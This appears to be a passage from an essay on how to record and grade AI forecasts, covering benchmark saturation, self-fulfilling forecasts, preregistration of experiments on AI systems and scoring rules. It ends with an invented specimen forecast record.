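A second source would help, but often there isn't one. Costa set out to forecast AI milestones, but he found the public evidence too patchy and ended up auditing it instead. Of the 71 quantitative results in his sample, 52 came from METR. He also found no estimate of training compute for 19 of 27 closed models, including every one in his sample from 2026. These gaps are a serious problem for anyone following Miller's advice to register the conditions behind a forecast. A researcher who thinks progress comes from computing power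 may never learn whether her condition held.

Relying on outsiders does have one benefit, which is that the forecaster can't nudge the result. (Cotra, who now works at METR, has less of this distance than most.)

### Benchmarks that wear out

A benchmark is saturated when the best models' scores are so close together, and so near the highest score recorded, that it no longer separates them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 widely used text benchmarks, and even in 43% of those less than two years old. Keeping the test questions private made no clear difference, although only four of the 60 benchmarks had private questions. Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated.

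Some forecasts can still be graded after a benchmark saturates, such as a prediction that an AI system would score 90% when the top five models all score 96%. Saturation does prevent grading of forecasts that one company would be well ahead of another or that progress would speed up, because scores have little room left to differ or rise. If the benchmark's owners withdraw or replace it, all of these forecasts become hard to grade.

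Converting old scores to new ones is only a rough remedy. Costa compared seven models that METR had measured on both versions of its tasks. Each doubling on the old version corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one, but with so few models the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.02 to 1.39. He estimates that it would take about 31 models to detect a 10% distortion in such a conversion.

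A forecast is better if it includes a plan for the end of its benchmark. Akhtar and colleagues advise people who create benchmarks to set rules in advance for revising or retiring them. Forecasters can similarly name a fallback measure and specify what happens if that fails too. The AI Digest survey had no such rule for OpenAI's risk categories, so its organizers had to decide what to do when OpenAI had already changed them.

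### Forecasts that change the outcome

Registering a trial of a blood pressure drug doesn't change anyone's blood pressure, but publicizing an AI forecast may affect whether it comes true. A famous forecast that AI will soon write most software might attract the investment that makes it happen, and a forecast of a dangerous ability might lead regulators to prevent it. The outcome is then weaker evidence of whether the forecaster understood AI. This is a reason not to publicize forecasts, but only for people with enough influence to affect events.

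Such a person could publish a hash of her forecast now and the forecast later. But she could publish 20 hashes and reveal only the forecasts that came true, so she would have to announce at the start how many forecasts she had hashed and when she would reveal them all. If she wants the public to have her warning immediately, she can instead make it conditional ("if no new law restricts such systems"), provided she doesn't add so many conditions that she can never be wrong.

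### Abilities nobody can describe yet

Doctors registering a trial expect blood pressure to mean the same thing in five years, but AI forecasters can't assume this about their measures. Cotra wonders whether the time horizon will still make sense once it reaches several weeks. A one-hour task is hard to divide among several people, but a project that takes months is usually a collection of shorter tasks. If AI systems could reliably do 80-hour tasks and divide larger projects among themselves, a horizon of 1,000 hours might not describe any further ability. She thinks dividing projects this way probably won't work completely, but it might work for many software projects.

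Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI has no good scale of ability. A point on a benchmark, unlike a degree Celsius, has no fixed meaning, so we can't say that AI improved twice as much this year as last year, even though we can compare two rises in temperature that way. If he is right, a forecaster should avoid predicting that progress will "slow down" unless she specifies a measure and treats the result as a fact about that measure.

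The best replacement is to forecast consequences already measured in familiar units, such as a company's revenue or the number of people working as translators. These are weaker evidence of what AI can do, and many other things affect them. If nobody thought of an ability in advance, nothing can replace the missing forecast. But when the ability appears, a forecaster can record that day that it surprised her, before it starts to seem obvious.

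### Preregistering experiments on AI systems

Recording a forecast about AI differs from preregistering an experiment on an AI system. An experimenter chooses the model, writes the prompts, runs the test and can repeat it many times, so preregistration suits this work much as it suits psychology experiments.

In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, a 2026 position paper, Michelle Vaccaro argues that researchers should be required to preregister behavioral experiments that use AI systems as subjects. To show how much freedom researchers have, she tested whether language models are prone to anchoring, the tendency for an irrelevant number to pull people's estimates toward it. She combined nine models with different prompts, questions, anchors and rules for excluding outliers, which gave 2,430 defensible versions of the experiment. On an index where people typically score between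 0.3 and 0.6, the results ranged from below zero to above one. Depending on the version they chose, a researcher could have published evidence that AI systems share this human bias, that they lack it, or that they have the opposite one.

In her template, researchers give the exact model version, its settings, the full prompts, and the rule for handling refusals to answer. They must also disclose how many prompts and models they tried before filing.

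The economist John Horton and his colleagues objected in 2023 that preregistration has little point "when it costs $1 and 30 seconds to run an experiment." Vaccaro replies that low costs make it more necessary, because expense no longer stops researchers from trying versions of an experiment until one works. For example, if there is no real effect and each run is an independent test at the 5% level, 14 runs give a 51% chance of at least one false positive (1 − 0.95^14). By Horton's figures, those runs would cost $14 and take seven minutes. Vaccaro adds that researchers now commonly register reviews of existing studies, although reanalyzing those studies costs almost nothing.

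This shows that researchers need some restraint when experiments are cheap, but a registration date may not provide it. A researcher could run the 14 versions in the morning and register the best one in the afternoon. Vaccaro's template requires a statement that data collection hasn't begun, which makes cheating more embarrassing but no easier to detect. Low costs also help skeptics, who can rerun the experiment with new prompts for another dollar, though she doubts that busy reviewers will. Her most convincing suggestion is to register a set of models and prompts and report every result. Low costs make this affordable, and researchers would have much less to gain from picking the best result.

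An earlier paper, *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023), presents a form for researchers who train programs to predict outcomes from data. They normally set aside some of the data for a final test and should use it only once. They fill in the first half of the form before training, stating what they will predict and how they will measure success. They fill in the second half just before the final test, describing the finished model and any changes to the plan.

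The choice of what to predict can greatly affect how accurate a model appears. In one case, a model that predicted whether a social media post would be shared at least ten times could be right nearly 100% of the time, because so few posts are. A model that predicted the number of shares explained only about 35% of the variation. Researchers who tried both could easily have published only the first result.

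Six doctoral students tried the form in 90-minute sessions. One came to prefer a different way of filling in missing answers but kept to the method already recorded. When Hofman and colleagues asked what the students would do if the final test results were disappointing, three described reusing the test data in ways that could inflate the reported accuracy. There was no comparison group, so the sessions show mainly that students can complete the form, and that completing it doesn't guarantee they understand its purpose.

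Someone forecasting 2028 can't look at the test data because they don't exist yet, so she already has the protection that the second half of the preregistration form provides. She can still decide afterwards which outcome counts, so she needs the first half as much as anyone.

AI researchers have had little practice with preregistration. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, write that AI conferences and journals don't require it, and that workshops devoted to it at NeurIPS, a leading conference, drew few submissions in 2020 and 2021. Some years ago the computer scientist Gundersen checked the top 20 AI journals and found that none accepted Registered Reports. One obstacle he mentions is that an extra round of review takes time, during which another team may publish the same idea.

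### Whether fixed records punish learning

A forecaster who learns something new shouldn't have to defend her earlier view, so it would be unfair to record only her first forecast. Keeping every version, with dates, makes it possible to reward her for learning. Suppose she puts the chance of an event at 30% for the first half of the year, then raises it to 80% for the second half, and the event happens in December. Her Brier score is 0.49 for the first half and 0.04 for the second, an average of 0.265 (lower is better). It seems right that she scores better than someone who stayed at 30% all year (0.49) and worse than someone who said 80% from the start (0.04).

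In response to worries that preregistration discourages unplanned discoveries, Vaccaro says researchers can still report them as long as they label them as unplanned. Forecasters can likewise enter an unexpected insight as a new forecast with its own date.

The objection is stronger against promises to act than against forecasts, because a company or central bank may have to do something harmful to keep an outdated promise, while a forecaster who changes her mind only has to admit it.

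### Whether records favor what is easy to measure

According to Newsroom America, reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model by rewarding successful attempts, has driven progress in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. It is harder to use where success is vague or slow to appear, such as in choosing a research direction. Tasks that are easy to grade are therefore also easier for AI to learn. A forecaster who records only questions that can be graded automatically will overestimate AI's abilities, even if the dates and wording of the forecasts are precise.

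She can include questions that need human judgment and accept that the answers will be less certain. METR's staff did something like this when they rated tests that AI systems had designed. It helps if several judges rate the work without knowing whether a person or an AI system produced it. Some of her most important expectations may still never fit a gradable question. She should write those down in ordinary prose and leave them out of her score.

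### A specimen record

The invented record below concerns one of these harder questions. The forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that AI's skill at checkable tasks will soon carry over to work that requires judgment. In November 2026, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful, and she expects that to change.

| Field | Entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | METR's staff will judge useful at least one in ten of the tests designed, without human editing, by the best AI system they try | Mostly reasoning; one exploratory comparison in economics suggests that detailed plans help |
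| Probability | 74%, assuming the question gets an answer | Evidence that repeated scoring identifies skilled forecasters; one score reveals little |
| Date | Filed November 24, 2026; amended December 1, 2026; covers results up to December 31, 2027 | Evidence from memory experiments |
| Source of resolution | METR's website as it stands on January 31, 2028 | Reasoning, supported by disputes over earlier AI forecasts |
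| Fallback | A published study in which at least three professional evaluators rate such tests without knowing who designed them. If there is none, the forecast has no answer but stays on her list | Reasoning, supported by the same disputes |
| Judge | Tomas Lind, a colleague who has made no forecast on this question | Evidence from medicine that mismatches go uncorrected when nobody has to check; no direct test with forecasts |
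| What a result should change | Her 60% rises to 73% after a hit and falls to 23% after a miss | Reasoning; experts update too little, but nobody has shown that writing the numbers down helps |
| Amendment log | December 1: changed "at least one" to "at least one in ten" and lowered the probability from 85% to 74%. The judge will grade both versions | Evidence from trial registries that version histories reveal changes; reasoning that forecasters will benefit |

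She amended the claim because the number of attempts matters. If METR collected 100 designs and each had an independent 2% chance of being useful, the chance of at least one useful design would be 87%, even though the system would fail on nearly every attempt.

The probability has to agree with the planned update. She gives her theory a 60% chance of being true, and thinks a hit is 90% likely if it is true and 50% likely if it is false, so the overall chance of a hit is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 74%. If she had kept 85% in one field and these numbers in the other, her judge could have pointed out the contradiction before the outcome was known.

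Costa would ask for more, including the exact model, its tools and computing budget, and a fixed procedure for testing the forecasting method on past data. Those details matter most to someone extending a trend line, and here there is no trend yet. METR will also choose the model and the tools.

The word "useful" remains a weakness. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) tested AI systems on questions about future science, and required that an authoritative source be able to settle each one unambiguously. METR is an authority on its own staff's opinions, but the staff may come to expect more of AI-designed tests as the tests improve, so a design that would have impressed them in 2026 could seem useless in 2027. The forecaster could guard against this by asking the evaluators to rate some of the 2026 designs again alongside the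 new ones.

The record also has no penalty for being wrong, but a bet could add one. If another colleague thinks the chance is only 40%, the two could bet at 57%, halfway between that and the forecaster's 74%. The forecaster would put up $57 against the colleague's $43, and each would expect to gain $17 by their own estimate.
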